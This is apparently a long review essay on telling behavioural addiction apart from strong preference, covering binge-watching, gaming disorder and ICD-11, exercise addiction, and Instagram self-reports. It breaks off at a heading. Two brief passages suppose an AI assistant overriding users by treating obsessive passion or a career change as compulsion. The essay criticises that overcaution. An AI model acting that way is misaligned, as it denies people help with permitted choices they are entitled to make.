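The time spent on an activity, which people often use to judge it, can be a weak sign of a problem. Fino and colleagues asked 209 students how many hours of series they watched each week, and the correlation with their problem scores was 0.26. Viewing time therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in the scores.

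People who have had an addiction give more weight to quantity. Kim, Hodgins and colleagues (2020), in *Transdiagnostic or Disorder Specific?*, asked Canadian adults for the most important sign that someone has a problem with a particular drug or activity, and analyzed answers from 2,603 people who said they had had such a problem. Signs of dependence (such as craving and impaired control) made up 30.1% of the answers, and patterns of use (such as how much or when someone does it) made up 21.0%. These people may know something that critics of time limits overlook. But the most common problem was with tobacco, where the quantity itself causes much of the harm, and the dependence category also included preoccupation and tolerance. The survey therefore doesn't settle which signs distinguish an addict from an enthusiast.

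*Thinking beyond cut-off scores in the assessment of potentially addictive behaviors* (Billaux, Billieux and colleagues, 2023) compared several signs among 7,983 television series viewers from an international survey. The 2,996 classed as problematic viewers typically watched at least three episodes and two hours in a session and said this had disrupted their lives. The other 4,987 reported no such disruption, though nearly half of them also watched for that long.

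The researchers then calculated how well each part of a binge-watching questionnaire separated the groups, and found that loss of control did so best. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic viewer scores higher than a randomly chosen unproblematic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Part of the questionnaire | AUC |
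|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.82 |
| Binge-watching | 0.81 |
| Desire and savoring | 0.72 |
| Engagement | 0.70 |
| Dependency | 0.68 |
| Positive emotions | 0.66 |
| Pleasure preservation | 0.62 |

The binge-watching result is weaker evidence than it looks because every problematic viewer had to watch at least three episodes in a session, while about half of the comparison group watched fewer. Items about wanting more episodes were therefore likely to separate the groups. This affects loss of control less, although people who have already said that watching disrupts their lives are likely to endorse its item about watching more than they should.

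Even the loss-of-control items misclassified many viewers. At the cut-off that Billaux and colleagues examined most closely, the items identified 54.4% of the problematic viewers and cleared 89.3% of the others. They flagged about 2,160 viewers, roughly 530 of whom had no problem, and missed almost 1,370 problematic viewers. Billaux and colleagues decided not to recommend any cut-off. They also had no clinical interviews to compare with the scores, because binge-watching is not a recognized disorder and has no agreed diagnostic criteria.

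### What clinicians and researchers agree on

Gaming disorder has official criteria. In *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder* (2021), Castro-Calvo and colleagues asked 29 international experts whether each criterion correctly identifies the disorder, is useful in the clinic and helps predict how a case will develop. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate statements over several rounds until they reach a level of agreement fixed in advance.

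The experts endorsed some of the nine DSM-5 criteria and rejected others. They rated tolerance and deception low on all three counts, and they thought that tolerance and playing to escape a bad mood could not distinguish problematic from normal gaming. Conflict and relapse were more valid signs, according to Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues. The experts approved of almost all of the ICD-11 guidelines and thought they were likely to avoid pathologizing normal play. Their one reservation was about loss of interest in other activities, which Ana might well show.

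Agreement among 29 experts doesn't show that the criteria work, since some of them may have read the same studies and shared the same assumptions. Still, their judgment fits the results of the binge-watching survey, where loss of control did best, and of the Spanish study, where tolerance was not associated with distress after accounting for the core signs. Their judgment differs from the Spanish results on escaping a bad mood, which grouped with the core signs in that study. The difference may come from the item's wording, because a person who plays for an hour after a hard day and a person who plays to avoid dealing with a debt would both agree with it.

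### Withdrawal and craving in enthusiasts

The binge-watching results give a reason to doubt withdrawal, which is usually considered a core sign of addiction. The items on dependency, such as being sad or annoyed when unable to watch, separated the groups slightly less well than the items on excitement about new episodes. If enthusiasts also feel bad when they have to stop, withdrawal may be little better than tolerance as evidence of addiction.

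*Exercise addiction* (2026), a review by Chhabra, Demetrovics, Griffiths and colleagues, retells the story of George Schuba, a professional baseball player. He would practice 200 to 300 swings, go to bed, and get up again because he couldn't sleep until he had done 600. William Glasser, who wrote about him in 1976, called this a positive addiction because the practice helped his career. Research on exercise addiction began with a 1970 sleep study in which students who regularly exercised slept worse and felt more anxious when they had to stop, though few people would call all of them addicts.

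The same objection applies to craving. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* (Allache, Auriacombe and colleagues, 2026) proposes craving as a central sign of both drug and behavioral addictions, but accepts that it is often normal. People crave food when they fast and company when they are isolated. According to the paper, craving in addiction differs because it persists when the person has not been deprived of anything, takes priority over other rewards, and is involuntary and unwanted.

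Some of these conditions are more helpful than others. Any strong preference takes priority over other rewards, so Ana's desire to play would meet that condition. Persistence is more informative, because her desire would be harder to explain as ordinary enthusiasm if she still longed to play right after a six-hour session. Requiring the desire to be unwanted is less useful, because that would exclude people like Frankfurt's willing addict.

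The evidence for craving is strongest for drugs. In a comparison of the 11 DSM-5 criteria for substance use disorders, craving best separated more severe from less severe cases, and people met it at a lower severity than any other criterion. For a hobby, a sign that appears so early might also appear in many people who have no disorder. Allache and colleagues cite studies in which people with stronger cravings to gamble or watch pornography were more likely to do so in the following hours. But hungry people are also more likely to eat in the following hours, so this doesn't establish that the craving was pathological. Neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11 makes craving a criterion for behavioral addictions, and Allache and colleagues say that researchers need more data on its role in the loss of control.

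Withdrawal and craving are therefore better evidence than hours spent, but their significance depends on how long they last and what the person does about them. Ben's irritability on his first evening without the game is unremarkable. It becomes more informative if he had decided not to reinstall the game but does so to relieve the irritability.

### Harmonious and obsessive passion

The psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguished two kinds of passion for an activity that a person loves and spends much of their time on. In harmonious passion, the person has freely made the activity part of their identity, and it fits in with the rest of their life. In obsessive passion, the activity became part of their identity under pressure, for instance because their self-esteem came to depend on it, and they feel they must do it.

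Vallerand and his colleagues measured harmonious and obsessive passion with separate sets of statements, and a person can score high on both. The statements about harmonious passion cover how well the activity fits with the person's other activities and how far it expresses qualities they like in themselves. Those about obsessive passion cover emotional dependence on the activity and difficulty controlling the urge to do it. Researchers have linked harmonious passion to greater well-being and better performance, and obsessive passion to distress and rumination. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues think that people who use social media heavily without a problem are likely to have harmonious passion for it.

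In practice, the two overlap more than their definitions suggest. Fino and colleagues cite a study in which scores for problematic series watching correlated at 0.76 with obsessive passion and 0.46 with harmonious passion. The higher correlation is partly due to both questionnaires including questions about control. The lower one is more surprising, since harmonious passion is supposed to be healthy. People with harmonious passion may sometimes develop problems, or the scale for problematic watching, which is based on the six components, may count enthusiasm as a problem. The Spanish results make the second explanation plausible.

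What Vallerand's model calls obsessive passion can also fall short of compulsion, if the person still has control. Consider a chess player who feels worthless whenever she loses and thinks about her games through dinner. She can stay away from a tournament when her father is ill, although she is miserable about it and checks the results. Her passion is obsessive, but she can still control whether she plays. Another player with the same feelings has repeatedly left the hospital to play after promising himself he would stay, so his passion has become a compulsion.

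So obsessive passion is best treated as a way of being attached to an activity, with or without a serious loss of control. People who have it are probably at higher risk, and a friend could reasonably ask how they are. But an assistant that treated every obsessive passion as a compulsion would override the first chess player as well as the second. Obsessive passion also shouldn't be treated as a third category between preference and compulsion, because people in it would still differ in whether they could stop.

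### Exercise addiction, a thousand papers and a dozen cases

Exercise researchers have had particular trouble telling passion from addiction. Juwono and Szabo (2020), in *100 Cases of Exercise Addiction*, counted more than 1,000 papers on the subject and only about 12 published case studies, nine of them in one self-help book. Meanwhile, the questionnaires produce very different estimates of how many people are at risk:

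- 0.3% to 0.5% in a representative Hungarian sample, and 42% in a study of 300 people at fitness centers, according to Juwono and Szabo;
- 6.2% across 13 studies with 3,635 participants, according to Weinstein and Szabo (2023), in *Exercise addiction*;
- 3.2% in one sample of ultramarathon runners and 17% in another, according to *Addiction, Passion, or Confusion?*, a case study by Szabo;
- 34.8% of elite Australian athletes, according to *The Prevalence of Exercise Addiction Symptoms*.

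Even the lowest of these figures, 0.3%, implies a lot of people. Juwono and Szabo applied it to British people who exercise at least five times a week and estimated that more than 25,000 were at risk or affected. A dozen case reports can't refute that estimate, because people who seek help usually go to a clinician, not a researcher, and clinicians don't publish most of their cases. The lack of an official diagnosis must also make cases harder to find.

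Juwono and Szabo looked for further cases on popular websites and stopped when they had 100. Each person had to have at least one of the six components and at least one physical, psychological or social harm. A runner who thought about running constantly and had hurt a knee could have qualified, although most cases had four or more components. Juwono and Szabo acknowledge that they couldn't diagnose any of the 100, or the 12 published cases, because there are no accepted criteria. Their search makes it more likely that exercise sometimes gets out of control, but it can't support a prevalence of 6%, let alone 42%.

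Weinstein and Szabo provide more direct evidence that the questionnaires overestimate exercise addiction, reporting that interviews identify fewer cases. They also describe a meta-analysis in which exercise addiction was more than three and a half times as common in people with eating disorders as in people without them. Someone who runs for three hours a day to lose weight may have a serious problem, but treating it as an addiction to running could leave an eating disorder untreated.

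Chhabra and colleagues agree that the questionnaires often fail to distinguish addiction from passion. They still think exercise addiction is a real clinical problem, and they emphasize the inability to stop despite serious harm as a sign of it. Griffiths's support for this view suggests that the two sides disagree more about how to measure addiction than about who is addicted.

### Three difficult cases

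Suppose a marathon runner is training on an injured knee. Her growing mileage is weak evidence of addiction, because marathon training plans require it. Training through an injury is more worrying. *Excessive Exercise*, a review of the research, describes case studies of people who felt unable to stop, soon resumed exercising when they did stop, and recovered poorly from injuries. But a runner may also decide that a race she has prepared for all year is worth some damage to her knee. The most useful evidence is how she responded when her physiotherapist told her to rest. If she disagreed and kept running, she made a decision, though perhaps a bad one. If she agreed to rest for six weeks, wanted to, and was running again within days for the third time that year, she has probably lost some control. It is also worth asking whether she is running to lose weight.

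A professional gamer who practices for 60 hours a week may show high salience, have increased his hours over the years, and have given up most of his hobbies. All of this is normal for someone at the top of a competitive field. The usual questions about harm are also less useful than they would be for an amateur, because gaming pays his rent. He could have a compulsion without it causing problems at work, since his employer would see only a player who practices hard. A better test is whether he keeps playing when it no longer helps his career. For example, if his team tells him to sleep before finals and he agrees that he should, but he regularly stays up playing on a second account anyway, his job doesn't explain the playing.

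The third person checks a phone 150 times a day, about once every six and a half minutes over 16 waking hours. At ten seconds a check, that adds up to 25 minutes. Some people check that often because they are on call or have a child in the hospital. For many others it is probably a habit set off by a buzz or a dull moment. Turning off notifications for a week or leaving the phone in another room would help distinguish a habit from a compulsion. A person with a habit might reach for the phone a few times, notice that it isn't there and go back to work. Someone who has resolved not to look at the phone while driving, and has already had one near miss, but still picks it up at traffic lights has a more serious problem, even if they check it only 30 times a day.

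## Harm, choice and the dispute over gaming disorder

A good definition of addiction has to leave out people who do something a great deal, and may even suffer for it, but are not addicted. Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?*, tried to write one. They defined a behavioral addiction as a repeated behavior that causes serious impairment or distress and persists over time. They then listed four situations in which a behavior should not count, even if it looks like an addiction:

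1. another disorder, such as depression, explains the behavior better;
2. the behavior does harm, but the person willfully chooses it, as in high-level sport;
3. the person is intensely involved for a long period and neglects other things, but without serious impairment or distress;
4. the behavior is a way of coping.

The group had ten members, including Billieux and Blaszczynski, and it invited other researchers to help revise the definition on a public website. Griffiths (2017), in *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities*, objected to three of the exclusions, those for other disorders, willful choice and coping. He argued that very few drug users would count as addicted if psychiatrists applied the same rules to them.

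### Other disorders, harmless intensity and coping

Behavior that another disorder explains is excluded because treatment should address the cause. Musetti and colleagues describe a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore. In it, Ferguson and colleagues concluded that problematic gaming was better understood as a consequence of other conditions, mainly mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), than as a separate disorder.

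Griffiths replied that doctors still diagnose alcoholism in drinkers who are depressed. He also pointed out that Blaszczynski had himself co-written a model of gambling in which some people become addicted because of underlying problems.

This objection is strong if the exclusion covers everyone who has another disorder, but weaker if it covers only people whose behavior would stop once the other disorder did. Suppose that a student starts gaming all day during a depression. If he returns to his old hours when the depression lifts, he probably never needed a gaming diagnosis. If he still can't stop months after recovering, he needs help with the gaming too. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes by surveying people only once. ICD-11 also excludes gaming that another disorder explains better, but Musetti and colleagues report that gaming disorder often occurs with ADHD, mood disorders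 or anxiety.

Griffiths did not object to excluding intense involvement that does no serious harm. The exclusion is redundant because the definition already requires impairment or distress, but it may remind researchers not to count enthusiasm as addiction. *Criteria for conceptualizing behavioral addiction should be informed by the underlying behavioral mechanism* (Tunney and James, 2017), one of five published commentaries, mentions the popular claim that becoming an expert takes 10,000 hours of practice. At 35 hours a week, Ana would need about five and a half years to reach that total. Tunney and James wrote that if dedication that looks excessive to an observer were enough to count as addiction, all experts, hobbyists and athletes might be behavioral addicts.

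The coping exclusion attracted the most criticism, from three of the five commentaries. The psychologist Barna Konkolÿ Thege argued that doctors diagnose substance use disorders in people who drink or take drugs to cope, so coping should not prevent the diagnosis of a behavioral addiction either. The group accepted much of this. Its reply, *Behavioural Addiction Open Definition 2.0* (Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues, 2017), narrowed the exclusion to temporary coping that is an expected response to common stresses or losses. The exclusion would still cover a widower who plays games every night for two months after the funeral, but it might not if he were still doing so three years later and had lost his job over it.

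Griffiths claimed that the three disputed exclusions would make it almost impossible to call any behavior an addiction. But Sándor, Münnich and Molnár (2020), in *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale*, considered all four exclusions for maladaptive daydreaming, fantasy so extensive that it disrupts a person's life, and concluded that none applied. They were lenient about coping, however. They acknowledged that people often daydream to escape pain, but answered that the daydreaming also causes distress and regulates emotions badly. The original exclusion should still have applied, because it covers coping even when the coping works badly.

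Griffiths also defended tolerance and withdrawal, which the group wanted to drop. He warned that removing them could increase the number of pastimes that researchers label as addictions. This is correct under his rule, which requires all six components, because four requirements are easier to meet than six. But many surveys accept any four of the six signs. If researchers removed tolerance and withdrawal from such a survey and still required four, fewer people would qualify. Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues still doubted that either concept means much without a drug.

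### Willful choice

The exclusion for willful choice is the most important one for distinguishing strong preferences from addiction. Without it, anyone who made a serious and lasting sacrifice for an activity might qualify as addicted.

Griffiths objected that every addiction he could think of began willfully. Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues agreed, but said that once a behavior becomes problematic, the person has lost control and it no longer counts as a willful choice. They kept the exclusion for willful choices to protect hobbies and passions that people pursue persistently but in a largely controlled way.

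This answers Griffiths, but it makes the exclusion circular as a test. To decide whether a harmful behavior is an addiction, a clinician must check whether the person chose it willfully, which means checking whether they have lost control, and that is what the clinician wanted to know in the first place. The exclusion therefore doesn't help anyone recognize a willful choice. It does make the useful point that harm alone is not enough for a diagnosis, but ICD-11 achieves the same by requiring impaired control.

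Suppose Ana, a junior doctor, gives up medicine to play video games full time. She has compared the incomes, and she knows that most players never make a living and that she may not get back into training. Two years later, she earns a third of her old salary and her parents barely speak to her. By most people's standards, she has suffered serious and lasting harm. She isn't depressed or coping with a loss, so the diagnosis depends entirely on whether she plays by choice.

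Ana's knowledge of the consequences doesn't settle whether she is acting by choice, because Frankfurt's unwilling addict may also know exactly what the drug is doing to him. Careful planning is better evidence of choice, but people also plan around compulsions, as when a drinker makes sure to get to the shop before it closes. Judgments about Ana are also likely to be influenced by what she gave up medicine for. The group's own example of a willful choice was high-level sport, and few people would ask whether Ana was addicted to rowing if she had left medicine to row for her country.

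Tunney and James suggest a test that doesn't depend on what observers think of the activity, which is whether the behavior continues after its reward has gone. Some gamblers carry on long after they have stopped winning, and people dependent on alcohol keep drinking after they stop enjoying it. If Ana's tournaments closed and she no longer liked the game but still played all day, it would be difficult to explain this as a preference. If she soon found something else to do, she had probably been in control.

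The test can't be applied while Ana still enjoys the game, even though a person may be unable to stop doing something they enjoy. An outsider can also misidentify the reward. A novelist who has sold nothing in ten years and finds writing miserable may still think the book is worth finishing. Tunney and James themselves suggest that dependent people may persist because they value the reward more highly than recreational users do. But a strong preference also means valuing something very highly. If dependence is only an extreme form of this, Ana's persistence would show how much she valued the game, and someone would still have to decide how much was too much.

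The same problem arises with children. Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues wrote that clinicians must determine whether a child is truly unable to control a behavior or is making a conscious choice that makes sense to the child, but they did not explain how to do this.

If Ana asked an AI assistant to help with her resignation letter, it would have to make this judgment with much less evidence than a clinician has. If it treated the loss of a career as proof of compulsion, it would wrongly label as compulsive anyone who gave up a career for a cause, religion or art that its designers didn't value.

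### The arguments over ICD-11

WHO faced the same difficulty when it considered whether to recognize gaming disorder. According to Musetti and colleagues, WHO brought together 66 experts from 25 countries in annual meetings on the subject starting in 2014, and included the disorder in a draft of ICD-11 in 2015. Most clinically oriented psychiatrists and psychologists supported the proposal, while many of its opponents came from media psychology.

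The opponents set out their case in Aarseth, Bean and colleagues (2017), *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder*, which had 26 signatories. They agreed that problematic gaming deserved full attention, but doubted that it was a new disorder. In their view, the research was of low quality, the criteria borrowed too heavily from gambling and drug use, and researchers disagreed on the symptoms and how to assess them. They also predicted that an official diagnosis would commit researchers to a confirmatory approach and stigmatize millions of children who play games as part of a normal life. They asked WHO to withdraw the proposal.

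Ten commentaries followed, most in favor of the diagnosis. Van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues (2018), in *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder*, then restated the case against it more moderately. They accepted that some people's gaming is related to problems in their lives, and that a diagnosis could have benefits. But they thought that a formal disorder needs much stronger evidence than a research topic does, and that the risks to society still outweighed the benefits, so they asked WHO to wait.

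The case for waiting is strongest if a diagnosis is hard to withdraw. Once clinicians use a category, researchers can recruit patients who meet its criteria and study them for years without asking whether the criteria were right. Musetti and colleagues give some support for this worry by citing Floros and Mylona, who found that the ICD-11 requirements for gaming disorder are essentially the same as those for gambling disorder and were carried over without a clear justification.

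Rumpf, Achab and colleagues, in *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, answered that the opponents had overlooked the clinical and public health reasons for the diagnosis. WHO's Vladimir Poznyak gave one such reason in *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*, saying that inclusion would help patients get an appropriate diagnosis and treatment. According to *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, a place in a diagnostic manual affects whether clinicians recognize a condition and whether insurers pay for its treatment. It adds that patients without a recognized diagnosis may go from one service to another.

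Supporters can also argue that refusing to define gaming disorder would not have stopped people from diagnosing it. Researchers were already counting cases with their own questionnaires and cut-offs. The ICD-11 definition protects healthy players better than a rule that classifies anyone who plays for 14 hours a week as addicted.

Researchers who agreed on how to define addiction disagreed about whether to wait for better evidence before making gaming disorder an official diagnosis. Kardefelt-Winther, van Rooij and Schimmenti, who had all worked on the 2017 definition, signed the debate paper against the ICD-11 proposal, while their co-author Billieux signed the reply by Rumpf and colleagues. Griffiths also signed the reply, although he had spent years arguing with Billieux about the confirmatory approach.

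### Treatment, stigma, moral panic and impairment

There is little evidence on treatment demand. *Natural course of behavioral addictions* (Konkolÿ Thege, Woodin and colleagues, 2015) describes a five-year Canadian survey that asked people who reported a problem with video games whether they had ever sought help for it. On average, 9.5% had sought any help and 4.5% professional help, but these percentages come from very small groups, with only one to four help-seekers each year. The low figures might mean that most of the problems were mild, or that people were ashamed or had nowhere to go. They don't show that gaming disorder isn't real, since gambling disorder is widely accepted even though only about 10% of people who have it ever get treatment.

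Aarseth and colleagues worried about stigma for healthy players, whose parents and teachers might start to see a hobby as a symptom. *Concordance* reports evidence about people with behavioral addictions, who face less public stigma than people with drug addictions, but enough to discourage some of them from seeking help. A diagnosis might give patients access to treatment but also make some of them reluctant to use it. The evidence in *Concordance* doesn't show how much stigma healthy players suffer because ICD-11 contains a gaming diagnosis.

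Aarseth and colleagues also feared a moral panic about games. Billieux, King and colleagues, including Poznyak and John Saunders, replied in *Functional impairment matters in the screening and diagnosis of gaming disorder* (2017) by emphasizing functional impairment. If clinicians diagnose only people whose gaming has seriously damaged their lives, healthy players have little to fear. *Diagnostic and Classification Considerations Regarding Gaming Disorder* likewise reports the view that a defined disorder need not affect most people who play.

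This is a good reply as long as the damage comes from the gaming, but a moral panic can also cause some of it. Suppose a 15-year-old plays for two hours every evening, does his homework and sleeps well. His parents have read that games are like heroin, so they shout at him every night and take away his computer. A questionnaire would record the serious family conflict this causes as a harmful consequence of gaming. Clinicians can avoid this mistake by asking what the arguments are about, which is usually impossible in a survey.

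The gaming industry also opposed the diagnosis. Musetti and colleagues quote the Entertainment Software Association, which claimed in 2019 that "common sense and objective research prove video games are not addictive". This went far beyond the scholars' criticism, since van Rooij and colleagues accepted that some players have real problems.

There is evidence that some of these problems are serious, but much of it can't establish their cause. *Moral panic and gaming disorder* lists studies that link gaming disorder to insomnia, obesity, anxiety and aggression. As *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* points out, most studies examine people at only one point in time, so they can't distinguish an anxious person who games to calm down from a person whose gaming made them anxious.

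Brain research gives the supporters somewhat better evidence. Musetti and colleagues describe a response to gaming images that appeared in people with gaming disorder but not in healthy players, even after prolonged play. They also describe differences in brain connectivity that reversed after successful treatment. If these results hold up, they would be hard to explain as effects of practice. But the studies vary in method, and researchers still need more comparisons between patients and healthy players.

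The World Health Assembly adopted ICD-11, which includes gaming disorder, on May 25, 2019. Critics raised strong objections to the quality of the research, and many of them still hold. Their argument against having any diagnosis was weaker, because people who have lost control of their gaming need help even while researchers disagree about how to measure the problem.

### The 2026 comparison with gambling

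Aarseth and colleagues had complained that the criteria for gaming disorder relied too heavily on gambling and drug use. This would matter less if gaming disorder closely resembled gambling disorder, which the *Concordance* review tested. The researchers collected 75 factors that earlier reviews had associated with gambling disorder, from sex and self-esteem to genetics and brain measurements. They checked whether each factor had the same kind of association with alcohol use disorder and six other conditions.

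Where data existed, gaming disorder matched gambling disorder on 98.9% of the factors, averaged over nine categories. Alcohol use disorder matched it on 92.2%, compulsive sexual behavior disorder on 89.7% and binge eating disorder on 84.9%. Shopping, work and exercise matched on between 67% and 74%. The researchers concluded that gaming belongs with gambling among the addictions, and that compulsive sexual behavior and binge eating deserve serious consideration.

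The figure for gaming is high, but it covers only the 69% of factors that reviews had examined. For work and exercise, only 20% of factors (15 of 75) had any data. Agreement means only that an association has the same direction, so a weak link counts as much as a strong one.

A more basic problem is that the review had no comparison with a condition or activity that nobody considers an addiction. Depression, or a risky sport that attracts impulsive young men, might also resemble gambling disorder on many of these factors. Every condition in the review scored at least 66%, and without a comparison it is hard to know what score would count as low. The researchers warn that they could not include functional impairment, need for care or response to treatment because studies were lacking. Supporters and critics of the gaming diagnosis disagree mainly about these three points.

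### Harmful dysfunction

Jerome Wakefield, a philosopher and social work scholar at New York University, has a general test for mental disorders that tries to separate harm from loss of control. He defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction, which means that a psychological mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do and the failure causes harm. In addiction, the failing mechanism would be the one people use to weigh their desires and choose between them. Wakefield judges harm by the values of the person's culture, not by the person's own feelings about it.

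A gaming disorder requires both harm and an impaired ability to choose. A professional gamer may find it hard to resist playing, but if he sleeps well, exercises and keeps his friends, he has at most a harmless abnormality. A gamer who puts on weight because she sits all day has suffered harm, but if her ability to choose is intact, she has no disorder either.

Most cultures would count Ana's lost career as harm, even though she does not regret it. Whether she has a disorder would then depend on whether her ability to choose has failed. This is a better question than whether she acted willfully, because researchers could in principle find independent evidence that a mechanism is not working, although gaming disorder has no agreed biological marker at present. It is also hard to say how a working mechanism would respond to video games, since humans did not evolve to choose between games and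 medicine. Wakefield thinks that such new stimuli can make the mechanism fail, but someone whose mechanism works perfectly might also choose a very enjoyable game.

Amendola, Hengartner and Wakefield, in *The Harmful Dysfunction Analysis applied to the concept of behavioral addiction*, tried the idea out on problematic social media use, with a plan that they had registered. They used answers from 7,510 Swiss pupils aged about 11 to 15 to the nine yes-or-no questions of the Social Media Disorder Scale, and sorted the questions into three groups:

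- **Dysfunction:** being unable to think of anything but the next chance to use social media, feeling bad without it, and trying to cut down but failing.
- **Harm:** neglecting other activities, regular arguments with others, and a serious conflict with parents or siblings.
- **Neither:** wanting more time, lying about use, and using social media to escape negative feelings.

They then compared a weaker and a stronger version of the harmful dysfunction test with rules based on DSM-5. The choice of rule could change the number of cases almost eightfold.

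| Rule | What a pupil had to report | Share of pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Substance use disorder | At least 2 of 7 symptoms | 33.2% |
| Harmful dysfunction, weaker | At least 1 sign of dysfunction and 1 of harm | 22.2% |
| Internet gaming disorder | At least 5 of 9 symptoms | 9% |
| Harmful dysfunction, stronger | At least 2 signs of dysfunction and 2 of harm | 4.2% |

Everyone who meets the weaker harmful dysfunction test also meets the substance rule, because the test's six symptoms are all among the rule's seven. About a third of the pupils who met the substance rule therefore failed the weaker test, and would be false positives if that test is correct. The gaming rule can misclassify pupils in both directions, since a pupil can meet it without reporting any harm or miss it with exactly two signs of dysfunction and two of harm.

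The pupils who met the stronger test had much worse physical and mental health than the others, while the differences for the weaker test were small to medium. Amendola and colleagues see this as support for the stronger test. But almost any stricter rule would select pupils with more problems, so we should expect a larger difference whether or not the idea of dysfunction is useful. It is fairer to compare pupils who met only the gaming rule with pupils who met only a harmful dysfunction test. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 3,789 Hungarian pupils, these two groups did not differ significantly on any health measure.

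The choice of questions creates another difficulty. A girl might long to get back to her friends' group chat, feel bad when she can't, and regularly argue about her phone with her strict parents, once seriously. These count as two signs of dysfunction and two of harm, so she would meet the stronger test even if she had never tried to cut down and was doing well at school. Amendola and colleagues acknowledge that sorting the questions required judgment and that other researchers might sort them differently. A test that required a failed attempt to cut down would exclude her and be closer to Wakefield's own idea.

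### How common gaming disorder is and how long it lasts

Estimates for gaming vary for similar reasons. *Concordance* cites a meta-analysis of studies from the Covid-19 pandemic that found an average prevalence of 5.3%. In the Canadian survey, an average of 1.4% of adults a year said that gaming had caused them significant problems. The Canadians were 46 years old on average and answered before the pandemic, so the figures are not directly comparable. The choice of diagnostic criteria also affects estimates within a single sample. Far more of the Korean adolescents met the DSM-5 criteria than the ICD-11 criteria.

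The Canadian survey is more useful for studying how long problems last. Konkolÿ Thege and colleagues followed 4,121 Ontario adults through five yearly questionnaires, starting in 2006. Each time, participants could tick any activity in which over-involvement had caused them significant problems in the past 12 months. The list included exercise, sex or pornography, shopping, online chat and video games, and the researchers added eating in the second year.

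Over the five years, 201 people reported a problem with video games. Of these, 153 (76.1%) reported it only once, 32 reported it twice, and none reported it all five times. Exercise problems were even shorter-lived, with 83.1% of those who reported them doing so only once. Eating problems lasted longest, though 58.3% of those who reported them did so only once in four years.

The yearly counts imply that 23 of the 201 people who reported a gaming problem first did so in the final survey, so they had no chance to report it again. Excluding them barely changes the result, since 130 of the remaining 178 (73%) reported a problem only once.

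Other explanations are harder to rule out. People who ticked an activity had to answer 21 more questions about it, so some may have learned to leave the box empty. Answering questions about their gaming may also have prompted some people to play less. A person with a mild, lasting problem might tick the box in a bad year and not in a slightly better one. The severity of symptoms also fell sharply after the first report, but this may largely reflect people no longer reporting a problem. Only people who reported a problem received the severity questions, so those who stopped reporting one probably counted as having few or no symptoms.

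A newer meta-analysis gives a less optimistic picture. Casale, Müller and Brand (2025) summarize work by Sun and colleagues, who found that gaming disorder is less stable than major psychiatric disorders but about as stable as gambling disorder. People who started with more severe symptoms also tended to have more severe symptoms later. The two results are compatible, because Konkolÿ Thege and colleagues also regard problem gambling as unstable.

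A problem can pass within a year and still be a disorder, as with many episodes of depression. But the Canadian results count against the belief that addictions get steadily worse without treatment, since most people stopped reporting a problem and few had sought help. The results are less informative about compulsion, because the survey asked whether an activity had caused problems, and someone who had freely spent too much on a hobby could say yes. The results also rest on self-assessment, since no clinician examined the participants.

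## People who call themselves addicted

The Canadian survey relied on people's own judgment that an activity had caused them problems, but people who call themselves addicted may not be reporting a problem. If Ben says he is addicted to his game, he probably means that he keeps trying to quit and can't. But Ana might tell a friend that she is "totally addicted" and mean only that she loves playing.

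Students use the word loosely too. In *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, one woman says she is addicted because her phone takes up a huge part of her daily life. Another says it because she constantly worries about keeping the phone charged. Neither reason involves wanting to use the phone less or having tried and failed to.

"I am addicted" can therefore mean that someone has lost control, that they disown the desire, or just that they do something a lot.

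### The Instagram survey

In "Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly" (Scientific Reports, 2025), the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood compared people's opinions of their own Instagram use with their symptoms. According to a press release on the paper (Nature Asia's *Psychology*, 2025), they surveyed a roughly representative sample of 380 American users with an average age of 44. Of them, 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted and 5% agreed substantially, but only 2% had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction.

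The 2% is nine people, according to Net Influencer's *Most Instagram Users Overestimate Their Addiction to Social Media, Study Finds*. With so few cases, the estimate is imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval, about 1.3% to 4.4%, is still far below 18%.

The figure also depends on the symptom scale, an Instagram version of the Bergen scale. Users rate six symptoms from 1 to 5, and a total of at least 24 out of 30 classes them as at risk. Suppose Ben had the same trouble with Instagram as he has with his game. He might give a 5 to withdrawal, conflict and failure to cut down, but only a 2 to thinking about Instagram, feeling an urge to use it and using it to improve his mood. His total would be 21, so he would not count as at risk.

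The answers on single symptoms suggest that this matters. The two rarest symptoms were withdrawal, which 4% of users reported having often, and conflict, at 6%. At least 6% of users, or about 23 people, must therefore have often failed to cut down, compared with nine people in the at-risk range. Some of those who failed to cut down may only have had a stubborn habit, but they had a better reason to call themselves addicted than one would assume from the 2% figure.

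Comparing 2% with 18% is also a little unfair, since people who "somewhat agree" that they are addicted may not be claiming to have a disorder. The 5% who agreed substantially are a better comparison. ScienceBlog's *Most People Are Not Addicted To Instagram, But The Label Still Hurts* reports that more than half of the people who felt strongly addicted scored below the symptom threshold.

The survey contains some evidence that people use the word "addicted" sensibly. Withdrawal, conflict and failure to cut down were more closely associated with feeling addicted than with having a habit. People who felt addicted also reported less control over their use, and more past attempts to control it, than people who described themselves as habitual users.

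Anderson and Wood think most heavy Instagram use is habitual, and 49% of their participants rated themselves as habitual users. They had argued the same about digital devices in a 2021 article, *No, you are not addicted to your digital device*. Holding this view beforehand doesn't make their data wrong, but another researcher might have described the same gap as a sign that the scale misses people.

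Their results may not apply to teenagers either. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María recommends repeating the study with people aged 12 to 30, who tend to use such platforms most. Another psychologist, Esther Rincón, says clinicians see very serious cases, including failure at school, among children and adolescents.

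### What the label does to people

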